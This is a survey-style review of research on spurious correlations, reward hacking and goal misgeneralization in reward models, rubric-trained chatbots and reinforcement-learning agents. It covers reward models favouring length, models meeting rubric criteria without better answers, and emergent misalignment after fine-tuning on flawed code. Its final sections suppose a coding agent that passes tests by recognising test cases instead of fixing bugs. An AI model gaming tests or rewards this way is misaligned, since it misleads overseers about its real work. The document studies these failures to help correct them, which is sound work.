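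*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared rubrics by clinicians and a language model for ranking AI-written medical notes. In the first four experiments, two clinicians' rubrics typically agreed on the order of about 74% to 79% of pairs of notes, ignoring ties, compared with 67% to 72% for a clinician's and the model's. In the last three experiments, the model's rubrics agreed with clinicians' at least as much as clinicians' agreed with each other, on 71% to 73% of pairs compared with 69% to 72%.

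Model-written criteria may still be too lenient. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, a rubric revised by people was generally stricter than the models' versions. Developers also can't fix a rubric just by making AI judges agree on it. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels increased agreement among the judges but not their agreement with people.

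### Splitting the model's internal representation

CausalRM, a method from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), does without a list of criteria. A reward model turns each question and answer into a long list of numbers before it calculates a score. CausalRM divides this information into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and calculates the score from the causal part alone. Three training goals shape the division:

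- The causal part should predict people's choices while holding as little information as possible.
- The non-causal part should be useless for predicting those choices. A second predictor tries to use it, and the network learns to make that predictor fail.
- The two parts together should be enough to reconstruct the original numbers, so the network cannot meet the other goals by throwing information away.

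These goals cannot guarantee that the parts match their labels. If people chose the longer answer 75% of the time, length helps to predict their choices, so training favors keeping it in the causal part. Limiting the information in that part removes length only if the other features make it redundant. *ZIN* identified this problem in pooled data, where a signal's usefulness for prediction does not show whether it is legitimate.

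The test results were nevertheless good. To test the effect of length, the researchers grouped preferred maths solutions by length and compared each group's average score. CausalRM's averages were almost the same, with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the other reward models gave clearly lower scores to longer solutions. This test is weaker than a swap test because it compares different solutions instead of short and long versions of the same one.

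In the flattery experiment, they planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 80% of the preferred training answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If the phrase was added to each answer independently, then in pairs where only one answer had it, that answer was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Planting the phrase lowered the score of ordinary training from 70.6% to 59.2%, but lowered CausalRM's only from 72.3% to 70.6%.

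That is strong resistance to a planted shortcut, but the phrase is more like a hospital tag than flattery, because it is the same for every user, while flattery depends on what the user believes.

A chatbot trained with CausalRM also performed better. It answered 89.6% of questions correctly on maths collections not used in training, compared with 83.1% after training with an ordinary reward model and 88.5% with the best rival method.

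### When a fix moves the bias elsewhere

A developer who knows that a reward model favours long answers could subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this with a small chatbot in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the chatbot also expressed more confidence and gave more wrong answers to open-ended factual questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Once long answers lost points, sounding certain was an easier way to get a high score.

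The image networks that relied more on a misleading object after learning to ignore the background had a similar problem. Reward models are harder still to correct, because the chatbot writes new answers in response to the corrected scores. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias or overcorrected, even if the true quality of every answer is known. None of the 30 published corrections they examined reported enough evidence to tell.

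They recommend optimising answers against the corrected reward model, then measuring the answers' correctness, length, confidence and flattery. Experts could add other features to measure, such as unnecessary referrals in medical answers. Software can also suggest features. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six possible biases from 50 pairs of answers, including redundant elaboration and polished language.

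### Physicians' criteria as a reward

HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, has the largest set of expert criteria discussed here. Its developers worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote criteria for individual conversations, and a language model checks whether an answer meets them.

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases, most of them judged by two physicians, and found a split verdict in 22.5%. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Which criterion they were judging explained at most 7% of the variation in disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in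 a conversation multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Adding the missing details to a conversation may therefore help more than rewording the criteria. The study covered physicians applying criteria, and two physicians writing their own rubrics could differ more.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model as well as to test it. In one version of their method, each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. The table shows their weights applied to an invented rubric for the patient with chest pain. Answer A omits the ambulance, while answer B is brief but gets the urgent advice right.

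| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---:|:---:|:---:|
| Tells the patient to call an ambulance (essential) | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Avoids suggesting a wait until morning (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about other symptoms (important) | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Explains possible causes (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 66% | 66% |

Any physician would prefer B, but the rewards are equal. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this weakness, in which meeting easy criteria makes up for missing a critical one, and discusses grouping criteria that must all be met. If the first two criteria formed a single item worth 1.9, A's reward would fall to 34% and B's would stay at 66%.

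Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing a judge model the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating. They trained a model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, tested it on 1,000 others, and scored its answers using the physicians' criteria.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---:|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating without criteria | 23.9% |
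| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria | 32.0% |
| Physicians' criteria | 34.8% |
| Model-written criteria based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Criteria specific to each conversation clearly helped, but those a model derived from a good answer worked about as well as those physicians wrote. Experts are still needed, since the reference answers also contain expert knowledge. Approving one good answer may be easier for a physician than writing a full list of criteria.

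### Meeting the criteria without giving a better answer

A model trained on a rubric learns to produce answers that its judge will accept. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger language models recheck the results. Among medical criteria that the judge newly marked as met, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one.

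The judges made three kinds of mistakes, about equally often. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, such as giving one of two required warnings. They gave credit for points that an answer implied but never stated, and they accepted a related point in place of the exact one. Experts can prevent some mistakes of the first kind by writing a separate criterion for each requirement.

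Even with the stronger judge, the trained model's advantage in the medical run depended on the rubric. The three models preferred its answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

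Criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while only 8.6% went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content. A model could therefore raise its score by adding facts, disclaimers and headings. Language models wrote these training rubrics, but HealthBench's physicians also put 76.1% of the weight on what an answer should contain, perhaps because that is easier to list than every way an answer could mislead.

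The evidence is limited because all the judges were language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the criteria would fix the problem. It still gives developers a good reason to ask experts to name likely errors and harmful additions as well as required content. They should also have experts compare, without looking at the rubric, some answers from before and after training.

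Other remedies change how the rubric is used. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training.

### Removing a spurious signal without asking anyone

Experts can write criteria only for problems they anticipate. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* presents GRASP, an alternative that looks for the unwanted signal in the changes that *fine-tuning* makes to the model. Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller dataset.

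One such dataset consists of computer code with hidden security flaws. Models that learn to write this code can also start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. GRASP's explanation is that every example teaches two things at once, how to write flawed code and how to act like someone with bad intentions. The method works in three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record how its weights change.
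2. In each part of the network that fine-tuning adjusts, find the single strongest pattern of change.
3. Discard the fine-tuned version and start again, removing that pattern from every update. If an update has a component of 3 along the blocked direction and 4 along another, only the 4 remains.

The model can still use what it already knew along the blocked direction, but fine-tuning cannot easily strengthen it.

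The strongest pattern is the spurious one only under three assumptions. The unwanted signal must push the weights in a consistent direction, the task must be varied enough to spread its effects over many directions, and the signal must surprise the original model more than the task does. The researchers prove a lower bound on how well the method finds the right direction, where 1 is a perfect match. Apart from an error that shrinks as the dataset grows, it is

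1 − 2*m* / √*k*

where *m* is the strength of the task's average push relative to the signal's, and *k* is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If *m* is 0.2 and *k* is 16, the match is at least 0.9. If *m* is 1 and *k* is 4, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing.

GRASP did well in three tests. After ordinary fine-tuning on the flawed code, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were malicious or otherwise misaligned. GRASP reduced this to zero, and the model still wrote flawed code 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. In a test with bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%.

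The third dataset contained financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from posts that leaned politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 33.6% to 47.3%, while with GRASP it rose only to 39.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning also lowered the quality of the model's financial advice from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.77. With GRASP the score was 0.99, so removing the political signal repaired only part of the damage.

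These tests suited the method because the researchers chose datasets where its assumptions were plausible. GRASP also defines "spurious" by how surprising a signal is, not by whether it is legitimate. In the medical test, the researchers wanted the model to keep giving subtly bad advice on medical questions because that was the dataset's task, though a doctor would have objected to the task itself.

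In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) studied training models on problems whose answers a program can check, another method that needs no expert. They found that this training reduced the models' reliance on spurious features. When a user suggested a wrong answer to an addition problem, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 82.6%. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained this way, fell only from 99.6% to 97.8%. However, the two models differ in many other ways. Also, few medical conversations have an answer that a program can check.

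The GRASP paper suggests inspecting the strongest pattern and making a "domain-informed judgment" about whether to remove it. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a chatbot on its doctors' letters, and the strongest pattern is a tendency to tell patients to come in sooner than general guidance recommends. A model trained on general text would give this advice a low probability, but it could be right for a hospital whose patients tend to wait too long. GRASP would suppress the advice unless someone who knew those patients intervened.

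## Expert constraints on agents that may learn the wrong goal

An *agent*, such as a program that plays a game or a robot that feeds a patient, takes actions that change what it sees next, whereas a chatbot or an X-ray model only produces an answer. Developers often train agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries many actions and learns to repeat those that lead to reward. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the agent may learn the wrong one, which is called *goal misgeneralization*. This happened with the agent that followed a bot instead of visiting spheres in the right order. An expert can sometimes prevent this, but it is harder than removing a column from a data table.

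### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of an agent learning the wrong goal comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The researchers always put the coin at the right end during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they later put the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

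Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels. This is weak evidence that it had even partly learned the right goal, because a program that only moved and jumped to the right got the coin in 55.5%, since the coin often lay in its path. The researchers attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

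Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, which would be 2,000 out of 100,000, was enough to greatly reduce the problem, and that doing so more often helped further. When Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of each level, it learned to find coins anywhere. An expert who knows that the goal is to get the coin can therefore ask the developer to move it during training, without having to guess which wrong goal the agent would learn.

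Variety in training helps only if it separates the intended goal from the wrong one. The CoinRun levels differed in their layouts and obstacles, but the agent still learned to move to the right. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that always lay within a region in one corner. The agents still relied on the location unless that region was quite large.

An agent can also learn a wrong goal from something useful. In another game, the agent collected keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening them. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it did not need before opening the last chests. An expert asked whether keys matter would have said yes, just as a doctor would say that asthma matters to a patient's risk.

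### Copying an effect of the expert's action

Developers can also train an agent to copy an expert's recorded actions, which is called *imitation learning*. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. A mistake about what causes the expert's actions is called *causal confusion*.

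Suppose a recording has 1,000 images, and the driver brakes ten times for 20 images each. The light comes on one image after the braking starts and goes off one image after it ends. Copying the light gives the wrong action on the first image of each braking period and the first image after it, so this rule is wrong on 20 images and right on 98%. But if the model drives the car by this rule, it never brakes, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

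Earlier results on diabetes and other prediction tasks suggested keeping features that are effects of the outcome, because they often improve accuracy. That advice does not apply to effects of the agent's own actions. A symptom is evidence of a disease that already exists, but the brake light gives no information about whether someone is crossing the road.

The same problem can occur when a model's input includes its own recent movements. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A model given the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one without it. But when it drove the car itself, it covered about half the distance the other model did and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other model.

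An expert who spots the brake light can tell the developer to cover the dashboard. If nobody can name the misleading feature, the researchers propose finding it by asking the expert what to do in well-chosen situations:

1. Train one network on the recordings while hiding a different random set of features each time. The network then contains a version of the driver for every possible set.
2. Let these versions act, and collect the situations in which they disagree most.
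3. Ask the expert what to do in those situations.
4. Keep the set of features whose version best matches the expert's answers.

Three features can form eight sets, but 30 can form more than a billion. The method avoids testing them all by estimating how much each feature contributes on its own.

Tests of this method used simple control tasks with the agent's previous action added as a misleading clue. On two of them, driving a car up a hill and making a one-legged robot hop, a small number of questions improved performance and identified the right features. An older method that also asks an expert for actions needed hundreds of questions to do as well on the first task and tens of thousands on the second. The demonstrations came from software, so these results do not measure how reliably people would answer.

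On three Atari video games, asking the expert questions did not work, but letting different versions of the agent play and comparing their scores did. The researchers think the questions failed because agreeing with an expert is an imperfect measure of playing well. Comparing scores requires no expert, but the developer must have a score and a safe place to test bad versions.

The method also needs each feature to be separate. When the researchers mixed the inputs of the hill task so that each number carried information about several features, the average reward after 20 questions fell from −140 to −165. For the Atari games, they first had to train another network to compress each image into a few dozen numbers.

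In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid both the questions and the need for a causal graph. Their method hides misleading features by using the developer's ability to choose a system's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides a feature that influences the expert. However, it also needs features that are already separate.

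### When the reward itself is learned

People who cannot demonstrate a task may still be able to say which of two attempts is better. A developer can train a reward model on such comparisons, as with chatbots, and then train a robot to maximise the score that model gives. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. The 52,326 comparisons for each task came from a known "true" reward, so the researchers could check what the reward model had missed.

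| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models scored the bad behaviour higher than the behaviour of robots trained on the true reward, so the robots had not simply failed to learn. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. The robot folded its arm and spun very fast, which earned a high score because the training data included no examples of an arm spinning at that speed.

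The feeding robot used a legitimate feature in the wrong way. Suppose *y* is how many centimetres the spoon is in front of the patient's mouth, with negative values behind it. The reward should be −|*y*|, which is highest at the mouth. If nearly all the training examples approach from the front, −*y* fits them equally well, because the two formulas are equal there. But at 20 centimetres behind the mouth, −|*y*| gives −20 and −*y* gives +20. The trained robot moved its spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

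High accuracy on comparisons is poor evidence that a reward is safe to maximise. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Training an agent on a learned reward searches for whatever scores highest, so it tends to find situations that the people making the comparisons never saw.

### Robots that ask which aspects matter

Tien and colleagues recommend asking people which features are spurious. Their experiments suggest that the answers would help with the reaching task, where deleting features that should not affect the reward, such as joint speed, drastically improved the robot's performance, and each additional one left in made it worse. Deleting such features did not help with the feeding task, because the reward depends on the distance to the mouth and that feature can't be deleted. An expert would need to say how the distance matters, for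 example that a spoon behind the head is as bad as one too far in front.

People can also add a missing feature. Whether a robot has scratched an itch depends on its arm's position, movement and force together. The reward model had all this information but did not learn to combine it, even with more data and a larger network. Adding a single feature that recorded whether a successful scratch had occurred greatly improved performance. In the feeding task, leaving the food out of the reward model's input lowered the success rate from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food.

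A robot can ask a person directly for a missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), a person corrects a robot's movement, and the robot checks whether its existing features can explain the correction. If they can't, it asks the person to guide its arm from positions where the missing feature is strong to positions where it is weak. To teach "too close to the face", for instance, a nurse could start with the arm beside the patient's face and move it away. The nurse doesn't need to describe the feature in words or know how the robot represents it.

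Another option is to ask about the goal instead of its features. Armstrong and colleagues let their CoinRun agent explore 50 unrewarded levels with the coin in new places. Their algorithm compared these levels with the training levels and produced two possible goals, reaching the end and getting the coin. A person then chose between two pictures, each showing one goal achieved. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that pursued both goals without asking got it in 65.4%.

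One answer was enough because the algorithm had already found the right pair of goals. The company that owns the algorithm has not published its details, so it is hard to judge how well it would do when the list of possible goals is long or leaves out the right one.

### Removing the opponent's paddle in Pong

In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past the other. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents could play well while largely ignoring the ball. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the heights of its paddle and the ball are 99.6% correlated. An agent can therefore place its own paddle by watching the opponent's.

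The researchers discovered this with an agent that bases its decisions on named objects, much like the concept bottleneck models described earlier. Software lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size. Fixed formulas then calculate relations between them, such as the vertical distance between the two paddles. A small neural network learns to use these numbers to choose actions, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree that a person can read. The tree showed that the agent was comparing the vertical positions of the two paddles.

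To confirm this, they made the opponent's paddle invisible but let it play as usual. Both this agent and an ordinary deep network trained on pixels fell to the level of random play. The ordinary network's attribution maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, suggesting that it relied on sensible signals.

The correction was to delete the opponent's paddle from the list of objects and retrain the agent. In the table, a player's score is points won minus points lost.

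| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent's paddle hidden |
|---|---:|---|
| Ordinary deep network | 16.4 | About random |
| Object-based agent | 17.2 | About random |
| Object-based agent without the opponent's paddle | 17.5 | Still plays well |
| Human | 14.6 | Not tested |
| Random play | −20.7 | Not tested |

The differences between the three agents in ordinary Pong are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the correction did not visibly hurt performance. The retrained agent won by returning the ball at angles too steep for the opponent to reach it.

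This is a clear success for expert correction, but the researchers had made the task much easier by taking the list of objects from the game's memory, where each object already had a name and coordinates. The agent's input was in effect a table, and deleting the paddle was like deleting a column. In a test with simulated errors, in which the software missed 5% of objects and misplaced the others by a few pixels, similar agents still learned to play eight of nine games about as well. But the list cannot represent some things, such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, so experts cannot delete or correct them.

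Pong is also an unusual example of a wrong goal. When the paddle disappeared, the agent stopped playing well because it had lost its clue to the ball's position, whereas the CoinRun agent skilfully pursued a different goal. Winning points was still the right goal, so deleting the clue was enough to fix the problem.

Sometimes an expert has to change the goal. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive child, but agents can score more by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the child, and the agent then completed the level. In a skiing game, they first rewarded the agent for being close to both flags of a gate, and it stopped between the flags. It skied through only after they added a reward for speed. Even an expert who understands a game can write a reward with a loophole, and may notice it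 only after seeing what the agent does.

### Finding situations that separate the goals

Other methods do not require anyone to name the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) train agents on the situations, or levels, where their *regret* is highest. Regret is the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent gets. The developer minimises the largest regret in any level instead of maximising the average reward.

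Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 990 of 1,000 training levels. A mouse that always goes to that corner averages 0.99 points. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it can stop while the mouse still does this. But the mouse's regret, the difference between the best possible score and its own, is 1 in each of the other ten levels. A program that picks the levels with the highest regret would keep showing it those ten until it learned to look for the cheese.

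The researchers prove both halves of this argument. If levels that separate the goals are rare enough, training on average performance can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. If training reduces the largest regret on any level to 0.02, the agent's average regret cannot exceed 0.02 on any mixture of the same levels, even one where the cheese is rarely in the corner.

In practice, training only approximates this. In two of three maze games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the goals. In the third, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. The best regret-based method worked in all three games even when only 0.001% of levels separated the goals.

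That method calculated the best possible reward in each level exactly, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks. A more realistic version instead used the highest reward the agent had earned in the level. In a game with keys and chests, this version did worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely did well by chance in the levels that mattered, so the program underestimated how much better they could have done.

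Expert knowledge is still necessary because the method assumes that training can reach situations that separate the goals, and that the reward is right in those situations. Somebody has to build a maze in which the cheese can move, and a reward that follows it. When no training level separated the goals, the method could succeed only if the level-editing program could create some that did. For a robot that feeds patients, a nurse might have to suggest trying positions behind the head and explain what should count as success there.

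An expert deciding which situations to suggest would benefit from knowing which wrong goals agents are likely to learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find objects of a certain shape and colour in mazes, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on a single goal, while others later trained on a second one. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often including objects it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first.

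The agents' choices fit a simple model surprisingly well. The model gives each object a score for each agent, and the difference between two scores determines how often the agent picks one object over the other. For example, if an agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should pick A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted which object an agent picked more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

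Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. An expert therefore cannot assume that agents will always follow shape, and would do better to test both.

The order of training also mattered. After training on a second goal, agents still valued features of the first, even those the second goal did not include. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more and learned less about the new feature. For instance, an agent that learned to find red crosses and then red rings might value rings less than one that had never looked for anything red. A correction late in training may therefore leave the old goal partly in place.

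Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, using a few numbers that change during simulated training. Its predictions were accurate even for types of training history it had not seen. A developer could use such a model to find combinations worth showing an expert. So far, it applies only to small networks that look for coloured shapes in mazes, where the researchers know every feature that could matter.

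### What a constraint would need to work on a larger system

Developers now use language models to build agents that can write software, search the web and send messages. Suppose a company trains such an agent to fix bugs and rewards it when the program passes a set of tests. The intended goal is to fix the bug, but the agent may learn the wrong goal of passing the tests by any means. Whether an engineer can prevent this depends on four conditions.

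**Someone must foresee the wrong goal.** The engineer will probably think to forbid the agent from editing the tests, but may not think to forbid code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Even in Pong, a far simpler task, nobody knew that the agents relied on the opponent's paddle until researchers read one agent's decision tree. Regret-based training makes foresight less important, but only for situations that the training environment can produce and reward correctly.

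**The developer must be able to separate the signal inside the model.** This was possible in Pong because the paddle was an item on a list. A language model has no separate entries for "fixes the fault" and "passes the tests", and both goals involve the same files and much of the same reasoning. The hill-climbing experiment shows that mixing even a few features can weaken a correction, and a language model has far more features.

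The constraint must change what the agent pursues. Hiding the tests would stop the agent from reading them, but it might still try to guess what they check. CoinRun shows why limiting what an agent sees may not be enough. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it continued to the right in all 114 trials, so hiding the wall would probably not have taught it to look for the coin.

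Even identifying an agent's goal can be difficult. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest beside the end wall and did not change noticeably when a coin was visible. Someone who studied only the estimates would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, but its actions took it past the wall.

**The constraint must hold in new situations.** The skiing agent followed its first extra reward and stopped between the flags. Tien and colleagues penalized a robot for straying from its training data, to keep it close to familiar situations, but the robot exploited the penalty too and performed even worse. A ban on editing tests might also fail if the agent gets a new tool that can change the test results without editing the tests.

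Pong met all four conditions once the researchers found the problem, at least in the situations they tested. For the software agent, the engineer can partly meet the first condition but would have trouble showing that the agent meets the others. A rule enforced outside the model, such as blocking edits to the test files, can still prevent a particular action, but the agent may continue to pursue the wrong goal in other ways.

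### Whether scale solves the problem

Some researchers argue that causal confusion will persist in much larger models if developers train them mainly to predict fixed collections of data, because, they say, the data often leave out a variable that determines whether a correlation holds. In an invented version of the pneumonia example, 5% of asthmatic patients die in hospitals that send them straight to intensive care, and 20% die in hospitals that do not. If half the records come from each kind of hospital and nothing shows which kind, the best prediction is 12.5%, which is wrong for both. More records in the same proportions would not change that prediction, and different proportions would only change the average.

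The argument applies especially to predictors that developers turn into agents. A model that only predicts recorded driving can rely on the brake light, because the recorded driver has already decided when to brake. Once the model is driving, that correlation disappears. A large language model could have the same problem if it learned from records of people's decisions that leave out what those people knew. Further training on real interactions might correct this, or might only replace the false clues with new ones.

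One proposed remedy is *causal representation learning*, which tries to find the high-level causes behind raw inputs such as pixels or text. Its supporters hope to model what people want without having to build a causal model of everything else. An agent could then ask for demonstrations in situations that distinguish between two possible preferences. This would help with the second condition, because the model would represent the wrong signal separately. But the methods are still immature, and they cannot separate features that always occur together in the data. Even a correct model of what people want would not meet the third condition, which is that the agent pursues it.

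Others are more optimistic about scale. People learn most of what they know about causes from books rather than by running experiments themselves, and language models are trained on descriptions of the same experiments. A model can learn both that two things occur together and that one does not cause the other. It can also infer a missing variable from other evidence, such as a hospital's description of its admission policy. On this view, a more capable model would need less extra training to act on the right causes.

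The optimists also argue that a capable agent would notice when its goal was ambiguous. In a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle, it could recognise that "get the coin" and "go right" both fit its past rewards, and then ask a person which was intended. They say an agent that could not do this would be too limited to be very dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues showed that a single answer can be valuable. But their algorithm was designed to look for rival goals, while the ordinary agent ran past the coin without treating its goal as uncertain. An agent that is able to recognise an ambiguity might therefore still not ask about it.

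A model that has learned the right causes from text might still not act on them. It could tell an expert that an action is harmful and then take that action during a task, much as the CoinRun agent estimated the highest reward at the wall but moved past it. If so, the expert would have to watch the model act as well as question it.
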